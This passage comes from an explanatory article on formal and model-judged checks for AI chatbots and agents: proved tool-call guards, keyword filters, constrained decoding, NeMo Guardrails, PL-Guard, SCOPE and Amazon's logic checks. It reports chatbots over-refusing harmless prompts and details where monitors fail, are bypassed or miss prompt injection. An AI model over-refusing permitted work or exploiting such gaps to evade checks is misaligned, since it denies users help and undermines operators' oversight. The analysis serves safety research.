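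The team also tested whether language models could do the analysis alone. Each model explained 587 policies in words, and the explanations were fluent and consistent. The models then had to predict whether each policy would allow each of 20 requests. The reasoning models were right only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another test, a model had to rebuild each policy from its own explanation. The best model produced an equivalent policy 94% of the time, and another did so 36% of the time.

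These models, which included Grok 3, are now several generations old. Current models would probably score higher, but Kong and colleagues' objection to unchecked answers would still apply to them.

### A proved check on an agent's tool calls

*LEANGUARD*, from November 2026, brings this kind of proof to language models. Its program lets a tool call through only if

(some permission holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no rule fails with an error).

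A missing flight status would therefore block a refund, whereas Cedar would skip the rule that needed it. Rules can also refer to earlier events. A rule might require the agent to look up a booking before changing it, or forbid the agent from making the same change twice.

The main theorem states that, for every set of rules and every situation, any call the program allows satisfies the rules according to a separate logical definition of what they mean. Lean checks the proof when developers build the policy, so the program doesn't need a new proof for each call.

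The theorem covers the program that applies the rules, not the rules themselves. If an airline forgot to forbid refunds on flown trips, the theorem would still be true and the refunds would go ahead. A developer has to prove separately that the rules prevent such refunds, as in the example with the solver. For the rules used in one group of tests, the team did prove that every allowed call has authorisation for each of its effects and, where it needs approval, a confirmation that the agent has not already used.

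The team tried the program on 278 customer-service tasks from *τ²-Bench* with five small and medium-sized language models. The agents made at least 33 changes that the formal rules forbid without the program and none with it. The program runs only the calls it allows, which guarantees the zero, so its effect on task completion is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the program and 70.9% when its refusals included explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when the refusals came without explanations.

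Completion of legitimate tasks fell much more in tests of resistance to prompt injection, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but many of the attacks failed, like the legitimate tasks, because the team had given the agents no permission to change data.

The proof has further limits, which the paper acknowledges:

- **The formal specification.** The 45 rules for the customer-service tasks take up 583 lines and cover only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model helped to draft them and people corrected them, and the proof cannot detect a mistake in that translation (a later section examines the problem).
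- **The trusted state.** The program gets its facts from the live database. If the database has not yet recorded a flight, the program will correctly apply the rules to the wrong facts.
- **The trusted inputs.** Some actions need the customer's confirmation. The proof covers whether a confirmation exists and is unused, but not whether the customer really agreed. In the tests, another language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced false confirmations.

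The theorem also applies only to calls that pass through the program, and it does not protect against harmful text in a reply.

Some of these gaps appeared in the results. The team used a language model to judge whether the agents had followed the full written policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the program and 6.5% with it, although every call in the second group had satisfied the formal rules. The team examined the flagged conversations and found requirements that the formal rules left out, false confirmations, and mistakes by the judge. The 6.5% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often agents broke the written policy, but the findings show that satisfying the formal rules does not guarantee compliance with the full policy.

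### What people still have to read

To know that 500 refund rules never pay a customer who has flown, somebody only needs to read the one-line property and have grounds to trust the solver and the data. The amount of reading then depends on how many things the airline needs to guarantee, not on how many rules it has, so the sceptic's first premise is false as stated. Similarly, Cedar's users can read a few short statements about how it makes decisions instead of nearly 16,000 lines of production code.

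But someone still has to define the properties correctly, which can be hard even for one word. AWS wanted to warn customers when a policy made their data public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that Zelkova could check for this only once AWS had a precise mathematical definition of "public". The definition assumes that a policy should give access to a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or people, and it counts any wider access as public. This works badly for internet addresses, because an office network can have thousands of them, and counting each as a separate trusted party could make an ordinary policy look public.

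Few customers have the skills to write such definitions. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes an AWS service, IAM Access Analyzer, that instead works out properties of the customer's policies and lets the customer identify which ones were intended. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains the method behind it, which condenses a complex policy into a short list of exact statements about who has access. An airline could similarly have a program list the kinds of booking that its assistant can refund, and a manager might notice one, such as a cancelled flight home, that they would never have thought to ask about.

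A list of refunds would not include compensation certificates, though, so they need a property of their own. If the airline leaves that property out, a solver cannot detect the omission.

The refund property was also easy to write because the airline's database records which flights a customer has taken. A property that forbids misleading advice would be harder to write because no database field records whether a reply is misleading.

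## Rules that test text: keywords, formats and model-judged conditions

A rule against misleading or abusive replies has to test the text itself. Developers can search the text for particular words, restrict its format, or have a model judge its meaning.

### Keywords

A keyword filter can guarantee that customers never receive a particular string, however the model behaves, because code searches every reply for the string and blocks any reply that contains it. Sometimes this is exactly what a developer needs. An airline can keep an internal password out of its chatbot's replies by searching for it, because the characters themselves are the secret. Mazza and Levi note in *SCOPE* (2026) that such filters need little computation and are perfectly repeatable, but miss anything that their patterns do not literally contain.

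In late 2024, typing the name David Mayer anywhere in a ChatGPT prompt produced an error message and ended the chat, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. The error also appeared when users had ChatGPT work out the name without typing it, which suggests that the check covered replies as well as prompts. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists six names with this effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

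OpenAI said a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, and it soon fixed the error. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, a syndicated New York Times report, found that four of the other names still caused errors. OpenAI did not explain how the tool worked, but a plain list of names would explain what users saw.

The same report describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who had trouble travelling and sending money because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the error. A filter on the name would treat the professor, the rebel and every other David Mayer alike.

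A name filter is also a poor match for the harm it is probably meant to prevent. Hood objected because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he had been arrested for bribery. A filter on "Brian Hood" also blocks true statements about him, and it lets the false claim through if the reply calls him only "the mayor".

The rule may have been a list of names, which would be easy to understand, but nobody outside OpenAI could see it. Some users speculated that it protected a member of the Rothschild banking family. When reporters asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say the name, it replied that it wasn't sure, which is what we would expect if the filter was separate from the model.

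China's requirements for chatbots include keyword lists. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The keywords have to cover 17 of the document's 31 safety risks, those involving discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". The other risks include copyright infringement, which a list of forbidden words could hardly detect, because copyrighted text consists mostly of ordinary words.

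TC260 also requires developers to put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. People, a keyword search and a trained classifier must each score a sample, which is sensible because a keyword search can only count listed words. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample that it should answer.

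The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the 90% pass rate and applies it to the model's raw output, before any filtering. It requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. A keyword filter on questions would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because a history student and a terrorist may both use the word "bomb".

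Long lists also block more text by accident. Suppose each of 10,000 keywords matches one harmless reply in every million. If no two keywords match the same reply, the filter will wrongly block 10,000 replies in every million, or 1%. A reviewer checking the keywords one at a time could miss this problem because each keyword causes so few errors.

Keyword searches can be badly wrong about something as simple as whether a chatbot has refused to answer. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 250 harmless questions to a chatbot whose prompt included a safety policy. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" counted 247 replies as refusals. A language model classified only 83 as refusing or needlessly limiting the answer. The model may have made mistakes too, but this kind of search also counts replies that give a warning and then answer the question.

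These errors all happen by accident, but people can also often get forbidden text past a filter on purpose.

### Formats

Rules about the form of a reply can give stronger guarantees. Dong and colleagues describe Guardrails AI, a tool that checks a finished reply against a specification and asks the model to try again if the reply fails. Constrained decoding instead prevents the model from producing an invalid reply. Guidance and LMQL, two programming tools in the same survey, can work this way.

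Suppose an airline's software needs a verdict from the model in one of three forms:

```
{"verdict": "refund"}
{"verdict": "decline"}
{"verdict": "staff"}
```

Constrained decoding repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
2. A program works out which tokens would keep the text on course for one of the valid replies.
3. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
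4. The software picks a token from those that remain and adds it to the text.

The reply can end only when it matches one of the three forms in full. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, step 3 gives each allowed token *t* the probability

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (sum of *p*(*u*) for all *u* in *A*).

For example, after the text `{"verdict": "`, the model might give a probability of 0.5 to "I", 0.3 to "refund", 0.15 to "staff" and 0.05 to "decline". No valid reply continues with "I", so the program removes it, and the probabilities of the other three rise to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

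The proof works by induction, like the one for the Simplex architecture. At the start, the text can be extended into a valid reply, and each step keeps this true, so a finished reply is certain to parse. Parsing can still fail if a length limit cuts the reply off early or the program that tracks the grammar has a bug.

But a reply that parses can still be wrong, such as a verdict of "refund" for a customer who has flown the whole trip.

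The grammar can even change the verdict. Suppose that, without the grammar, the model is equally likely to begin with "refund" or "staff". After "staff" it always closes the quotation mark, but after "refund" it does so only 1% of the time and otherwise adds a condition, such as "if the first flight is unused". It would then produce one valid "refund" for every 100 valid "staff" verdicts. With constrained decoding, it returns "refund" half the time because the grammar blocks the conditions, so the airline's software receives a firm refund verdict where the model would usually have given a qualified one.

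A grammar can also limit a chatbot to replies that staff have written in advance. If the airline approves 40 replies and the grammar permits only those, no customer can receive an unapproved sentence. The sceptic's third premise, that covering a model's outputs needs many rules, is false for such a chatbot, although it may still send the wrong one of the 40. Older dialogue systems chose their replies from a closed set in much the same way. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, call such systems rigid and point out that people have to put a lot of work into designing and updating them. (The section on agents' actions covers format checks on tool calls.)

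### One message through NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, combines readable rules with replies that a language model writes freely. Developers write the rules, called flows, in a language that mixes English and Python. In one flow from NVIDIA's documentation, whenever the user expresses a greeting, the chatbot returns it and asks how the user is. This rule is easy to understand, but the system still has to decide which messages express a greeting.

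NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes how this works in a chatbot that answers questions about a US jobs report. A user asks how many unemployed people there were in March. The developer has already supplied example questions, each labelled with the user's intent. "What is this month's unemployment rate?" is labelled "ask about headline numbers", and a question about the number of long-term unemployed is labelled "ask about household survey data".

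The software finds the five examples closest in meaning to the new question and puts them in a prompt. From this prompt, a language model writes a label, in this case "ask about headline numbers". If the developer has written a flow for that label, the software follows it. No flow exists for this label, so a language model also chooses the next step, which is to respond about headline numbers. The software then retrieves passages from the report, and a language model writes the answer.

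The label determines which rule applies. Either label would have been reasonable here, because the US government counts unemployed people through its household survey. If the developer had written a special rule for household survey data, that rule would not have run. The language model can also invent a label that isn't on the developer's list and doesn't match any flow.

The chatbot in the guide answers that 8.4 million people were unemployed in March 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 9.7 million unemployed that month. The 8.4 million in its report referred to jobs: there were that many fewer payroll jobs than in February 2020. The software gave the false answer even though it had followed every stage of the process.

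NVIDIA suggests adding a flow that scores the accuracy of such answers and removes any that score below 0.5. The flow is easy to read, but it relies on a separate method to produce the score. In the version that Rebedea and colleagues tested, a language model judged whether the source text supported the answer. It was right about 80% of the time on a set in which half the answers were supported.

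The toolkit's moderation rules work in a similar way. One has a language model judge whether a reply is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person" and removes the reply if the answer is no. The code printed with the paper treats any answer containing the letters "no" as a no, so the rule would also remove a reply if the model answered "Yes, it is not harmful". Even so, with checks on both prompts and replies, the system blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% without them, and wrongly blocked 2% of helpful ones. These results are for GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than today's models. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

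Developers may choose conditions that are harder to inspect to save time and money. *Output guardrails* (2024) describes such a choice for GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot. The team considered asking a language model about each rule separately, which would have been more transparent. It instead put all the rules into one prompt for GPT-4o, because a single call was faster and cheaper and had done well in tests. The team planned to watch for wrongly blocked answers once the service went live.

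### Splitting one judgement into several

A single rule such as "block the reply if it is harmful" covers every reply a model could write. Covering free text therefore does not require many rules, and the sceptic's third premise fails here too. But it is hard to predict from the rule alone which replies will be blocked, so some researchers split the judgement into narrower questions and use a program to combine the answers.

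Chatterji and colleagues take this approach in PL-Guard. One of its rules classes a reply as unsafe if the request seeks help with wrongdoing and the reply gives steps. For each condition, a language model receives the request and the reply and has to answer "True" or "False". The system uses the probabilities of these two tokens, *q*(True) and *q*(False), to give the condition the probability

*q*(True) / (*q*(True) + *q*(False)).

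A logic program then applies the rules, multiplying the probabilities when a rule needs two conditions. In one example, a chatbot refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. The product is about 0.54, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system classed the reply as a wrong refusal and told the chatbot to answer.

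Multiplication treats the two conditions as independent, which can make a rule trigger less often than its wording suggests. If the model is 70% sure that a request seeks help with wrongdoing and 70% sure that the reply gives steps, the product is 0.49 and the rule does not trigger. But a request for help with wrongdoing may make such a reply more likely, so the true chance that both conditions hold could be as high as 70%. As with the dyeing rules, a reader also needs to know how the program combines the rule's conditions.

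The team compared PL-Guard with three alternatives on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which contain alarming words, and 200 harmful ones. Another language model judged the replies.

| Method | Unsafe answers to 200 harmful prompts | Wrong refusals of 250 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 (0.0%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Language model as judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) |
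| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) |

PL-Guard gave 11 fewer unsafe answers than the ordinary judge but refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1 in 100, then at the same rates PL-Guard would prevent five or six more unsafe answers in every 10,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 900 more harmless ones. That might suit a service where one unsafe answer could be disastrous, but probably not an airline's help desk.

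PL-Guard makes mistakes easier to trace. In one case, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, and the chatbot directed the user to a government office. The model gave a probability of only 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was. The rules worked correctly on these numbers and left the reply alone, but the benchmark counts the reply as unsafe. The team traced the fault to the conditions and proposed new ones about privacy and authorisation. However, PL-Guard only advises the chatbot, which writes the final reply and may not follow the advice.

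SCOPE uses AI to write the rules as well as judge the conditions. Mazza and Levi designed it to turn a written policy into a Python program that sends narrow questions to a small language model. One of their test policies requires a customer-service agent to escalate a case when the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. A model has to judge whether two messages are about the same problem, and code can then count the repeats without error.

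During development, AI models write the program, look for cases where it departs from the policy, and revise it. A "teacher" model labels each new case without seeing the label the case's author intended, and the system keeps the case only if the two labels agree. This is a sensible check, but Claude Opus 4.8 filled all these roles, so both labels could reflect the same misunderstanding of the policy.

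The table compares the resulting programs, run on the small model GPT-5.4 nano, with two models that received the whole policy. The scores are the share of correct verdicts, except in the last row, where they measure the overlap between the chosen items and the correct ones.

| Task | GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE program | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an automated critic of fitness messages | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
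| Decide whether an agent escalated correctly | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Check an agent's research plan | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Find the dashboard items a user means | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

SCOPE greatly improved the small model's results, although its programs still gave the wrong verdict in 13% to 18% of cases on the first three tasks. The verdicts were also more consistent. When Mazza and Levi ran the dashboard task five times, the answer changed at least once in 5% to 7% of cases with SCOPE programs on two open-weight models, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 with the whole policy. Consistent verdicts are easier to audit, but a program can also make the same mistake every time.

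A developer could try to prove that the escalation program always escalates after the model has answered "same problem" often enough, but the proof would cover the code, not the model's answers. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the correctness of the whole program depends on the teacher's reading of the policy, and they call its verification an open problem. Splitting the policy may also matter less as models improve. With a stronger model, the search on the fitness task ended with a single question, so the program was close to an ordinary prompt.

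Researchers have also written logical rules about a model's internal activity. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) identified 134 patterns of activity in a small language model that seemed to correspond to meaningful concepts. Their best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight of these patterns are strongly active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of safe ones. The rule fits on one line, but every pattern responded to several kinds of harmful content, so a reader cannot tell what any combination of eight means.

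### What no checker can decide

When the text is computer code, no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever print a credit card number. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't.

If a checker could always tell whether a program will print a card number, it could also tell whether any program will ever finish. We could take any program *P*, hide everything it prints, and add an instruction to print a card number once *P* has finished. The new program would print a card number exactly when *P* finishes, so checking it would show whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

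The theorem still leaves developers several options. A checker can approve only the programs it can prove safe, though it will reject some harmless ones. Developers can also have the model write in a restricted language such as Cedar, which is designed for access policies and has no general loops. Or they can run the code on a machine that holds no card numbers.

Rice's theorem concerns programs, so it doesn't rule out an exact test for harm in ordinary prose. If people had an exact definition of harmful text, some program could in principle apply it to every reply of up to 1,000 characters, because the number of such replies is finite. The first difficulty is that people have no agreed formal definition. Chatterji and colleagues question their benchmark's verdict on the official-record request, since sending someone to the proper government office is arguably safe. The second is that harm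 can depend on facts outside the text, such as whether the person asking about paracetamol has liver disease. A company can settle the definition for narrower matters, such as its own refund terms, and Amazon's logic-based checks on chatbot replies require it to do so.

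## Translating text into logic before checking it

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answer with a company's written policy. Language models translate both into formal logic, a task known as autoformalization, and an SMT solver tests whether the answer follows from the policy. If this worked perfectly, an airline could prove that its chatbot's answer about refunds was correct.

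*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the system. Nearly all of them work for AWS, which sells the system.

### Turning a policy into rules

The first stage happens once for each policy, before any customer asks a question. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements that logic can express. For each statement, the model defines variables and writes rules about them. Each variable has a name, a type and an English description. For example, `isLowSeason` is a true-or-false variable described as "Whether the admission day is in the low season". If a rule has faulty syntax, the software sends the error back to the model to fix.

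The software then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing. This step can introduce new mistakes, for example by merging the payer and the passenger if one passage uses "the customer" for the payer and another uses it for the passenger.

One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. An and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to inspect so many rules by hand, so the service gives them other ways to vet the result:

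- A program looks for unused variables and contradictory rules.
- Fixed templates turn the rules into "if … then" sentences for people who cannot read logic. No language model is involved, so it cannot invent anything at this step.
- An SMT solver generates scenarios that the rules allow, and an expert judges whether each one should be possible.
- Users write test questions and answers with the verdicts they expect.

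AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a report that links every rule to the statements it came from. A refunds manager, for example, can then compare a rule with those statements without learning formal logic.

### Turning an answer into a verdict

The second stage runs for every answer. Several language models (three in the published tests) each translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion. In one of AWS's examples, a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the conclusion is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The policy gives leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service, so the conclusion follows.

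An SMT solver compares the translations by meaning, so two models can word a formula differently and still agree. By default, all three have to agree before the system relies on a translation. Writing *M* for the policy's rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the conclusion, the possible verdicts are:

| Verdict | When the system returns it |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |
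| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text |
| Impossible | *P* contradicts *M* |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* together imply that *C* is false |
| Valid | *M* and *P* together imply *C* |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* leave open whether *C* is true |

The system tests for "impossible" before "valid" because in logic anything follows from a contradiction. Without that test, a customer who described an impossible booking could make any answer valid.

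An "impossible", "invalid" or "valid" verdict comes with the rules that led to it. A "satisfiable" verdict comes with two scenarios, one in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. An auditor can examine these rules and scenarios more easily than a language model's opinion.

### Can the visitor afford the park?

An and colleagues illustrate the system with a park's admission policy. The regular fee is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission in credits. The park sells credits in fives at $0.60 each, and each is worth $1. Anyone who uses credits can get a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

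A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| Spent after tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

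The visitor can get in with about six cents to spare. Two older Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer directly and labeled it valid. They dismissed the credits because using them reduces the discount. Amazon's system returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor buys credits and gets in, and another in which the visitor doesn't buy them and can't get in.

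This is better than the language models' verdict but still too weak. The visitor asked whether they *can* visit, and they can, so "No" is wrong. The translation treats using credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, when it is a choice the visitor can make.

The verdict also depends on how the model translated "the final expense". It applied the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.125 admission fee instead, it would be $3.81, the total would be $35.94, and the chatbot's "No" would be correct. The policy's wording allows both readings, so someone at the park has to say which one the park meant.

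### Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions

To test the system, An and colleagues adapted a set of questions about 59 documents into 563 examples, of which 377 were correct answers and 186 were answers the system should not approve. Most of the 186 were correct answers that the team had made wrong by removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. The rest were answers to questions that the documents could not settle. The team ran each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody had vetted the rules that the system extracted from the documents.

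The table compares three versions of Amazon's system with language models that judged the answers directly. It also includes SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between a model's responses.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
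| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% | 43.5% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Language-model judge, three verdicts agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| Language-model judge, one verdict | 400 (35.4%) | 35 | 8.0% | 97.9% | 54.6% |
| Language-model judge, extended reasoning | 622 (55.0%) | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 (86.3%) | 118 | 10.8% | 93.0% | 83.8% |

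The team defines soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

They divide wrong approvals by all decisions because companies running chatbots reasonably want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. But someone looking at a "valid" verdict needs to know how likely that verdict is to be wrong. Of the system's 179 "valid" verdicts, 10 were wrong, or 5.6%.

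The language-model judge with extended reasoning did only slightly worse on this measure, at 7.3%, and approved nearly four times as many correct answers. With a single translation, Amazon's system performed much like the judge whose three verdicts had to agree. This test gives little evidence that translating into logic by itself makes an approval more reliable. Most of the improvement came from requiring three translations to agree, which also cut approvals of correct answers by almost half.

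LINC, another system that translates text into logic, wrongly approved only one answer. But it approved just 75 correct answers and produced no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

### Two meanings of "sound"

Logicians call a method of proof sound if it can never prove something false from true premises. The solver in Amazon's system is meant to be sound. If it has no bugs, a "valid" verdict means that the translated conclusion is true whenever the translated premises and rules are true.

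The 99.4% is the measured success rate of the whole system, including the language models that translate, on one set of questions. It could change with a different policy, model or mix of right and wrong answers.

A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards withholding approval, so they also report the share of correct answers that the checker approves.

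The score also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. A third of the test decisions were about answers that should not be approved, so a checker that approved everything would score 67%. If a chatbot got only 1 answer in 100 wrong, the same checker would score 99% and meet the team's target of "at least 99%" without checking anything.

A better chatbot would also make the system's approvals more trustworthy. In the test, the system approved 14.9% of correct answers and 1.8% of the others. If those rates held for a chatbot that gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, about 1 approval in 830 would be wrong. A "valid" verdict would then be useful evidence, although most correct answers would not receive one.

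This estimate assumes that real mistakes resemble the ones in the test. The team generated most of the test's wrong answers mechanically and acknowledges that real chatbots may make different mistakes. The 558 decisions also came from only 186 examples, so as few as four examples could account for all ten wrong approvals.

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which announced the service's general release, also promises "provable assurance". AWS does not explain there how it measured the 99%. In the table above, the system's accuracy is 42.4%, lower than the 67% that a checker would get by approving every answer. Accuracy is a harsh measure for a system meant to withhold approval when in doubt, because it counts every correct answer left unapproved as a mistake. But AWS chose the word "accuracy", and the only figure near 99% in the table is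 for soundness.

### How much do agreement and vetting help?

A solver cannot detect a wrong translation, so AWS relies on repeated translation to catch errors and on people to correct the rules.

Repeated translation helps, but much less than it would if the models made independent mistakes. With one translation, the system approved 27 of the 558 answers it should have rejected, or 4.8%. With three, it approved ten. If three translations went wrong independently at the 4.8% rate, all three would do so about once in 9,000 cases, and we would expect no wrong approvals in this test. Some of the ten may come from the unvetted rules, which all three translations rely on, and some from three models misreading a sentence in the same way.

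The evidence on vetting comes from a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with a broad statement that customers who did not travel get no refund if their flight operated, and later lists exceptions. The language model turned both parts into rules without connecting them. When the team tested an answer about a customer denied boarding, the system returned "impossible" and named the two conflicting rules, so the team knew where to add the exception.

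Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether customers who waited and then flew qualify. It is also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it.

Before the team spent several hours of staff time on corrections, the system approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 others. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. This is encouraging, but the system still failed to approve more than half of the correct answers, and the team kept only about a third of the tests separate from the vetting process. Even if all the tests had been new, zero wrong approvals out of 18 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 15%.

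Withholding approval is less of a problem if the chatbot can try again. Using vetted policies from six businesses, An and colleagues gave the system's feedback to a language model and had it revise its answers. After three rounds, the system approved 46% of the answers, up from 9%. But the same system gave the feedback and judged the revisions, and repeated attempts can produce a wrong answer that an imperfect checker approves, as with Kong and colleagues' loop.

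In a similar experiment on the main set of questions, the team had other methods mark the final answers. About 10% of all answers passed Amazon's system but not the language-model judge. The judge also rejects many correct answers, so this is not an error rate. Amazon's system did better than the other methods on 14 questions that the documents could not answer. It ended up approving one answer, while the judge approved nine of its own revised answers and three other methods approved all 14.

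### What a "valid" verdict leaves out

AWS describes the checks more carefully in its documentation than in its announcement. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system might return "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. AWS expects the finding to list the fake note as text the system could not translate, and it tells developers to treat such text as a warning. Code that checks only the verdict would miss the warning.

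Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that a formula can be faithful to a sentence only relative to a chosen vocabulary. For example, a translator could represent "Every student passed some exam" with a single property, "passed some exam", that each student has. The result is correct, but no later rule could distinguish one exam from another. Similarly, a variable called `hasDoctorsNote` could be a fair translation of a school's policy but be unable to represent whether the note was forged. Brunello and colleagues also warn that wrong formulas can produce the right verdict, so a good score on verdicts does not show that the translations were good.

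The premises are another weak point, because they often come from the customer's question. Suppose a customer wrongly writes that the airline cancelled their flight, and the chatbot replies that they can have a refund. The system could correctly find this answer valid, since it follows from the policy and what the customer wrote. The check on the airline's refund function avoids this problem by getting the flight's status from the database.

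The service also reports its findings without blocking anything, which AWS calls "detect mode". The company has to write its own code to send the reply, rewrite it or ask the customer a question, depending on the finding. If that code only logs the findings, a reply shown to contradict the policy still reaches the customer.

The service also has practical limits. It works only in US English and does not protect against prompt injection. An and colleagues report that checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is a long wait in a chat.

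### Newer models and an old benchmark

Language models have become much better at translating into formal languages, and some widely quoted figures are out of date. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents and formal methods and concluded that writing the specification is the bottleneck. They based this mainly on one benchmark, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were correct. They argue that checking a plan against a wrong specification gives "false assurance".

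*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a task, such as restacking blocks, and writes the starting position and the goal in PDDL, a language that planning programs can read. Another program then tests whether the result describes the same task as a reference version. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% could be solved by a planner, but only 24.8% described the right task. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2% after extra training on such translations.

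A planner would therefore have found a correct plan for the wrong task about 70% of the time. Many of the errors were simple, though. The models kept sorting objects into types, which is common in PDDL but not allowed in two of the three kinds of task.

Newer models have almost eliminated these errors. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested such models on samples of about 60 *Planetarium* problems. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right, or 98.3% when the prompt included a worked example, and Opus 4.7 got them all right. The models could revise their work after automatic feedback, but at least 93% of their first attempts were already correct. The range that Dantas and colleagues report therefore applies to 2024 models and is not a lasting limit.

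Rosa and colleagues also tried harder planning problems involving time and quantities. Their automatic checks accepted 93% to 100% of the two models' final translations, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference version exactly. A translation can differ from the reference and still be correct, so these figures do not show how many were wrong. Still, the gap is large enough that passing the automatic checks is weak evidence that a translation describes the intended problem.

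Better models would probably help Amazon's system approve more correct answers, although they would also help competing language-model judges. Better models would help less with unclear policies. The *Planetarium* descriptions are precise and the model receives a fixed vocabulary, but a company's policy may have no precise meaning until someone decides what a phrase like "the final expense" covers.

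### Translating there and back

*Planetarium* can score translations because it has a reference version of every problem. A company that translates its own policy has no such reference. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a test that works without one:

1. A language model translates a rule into logic.
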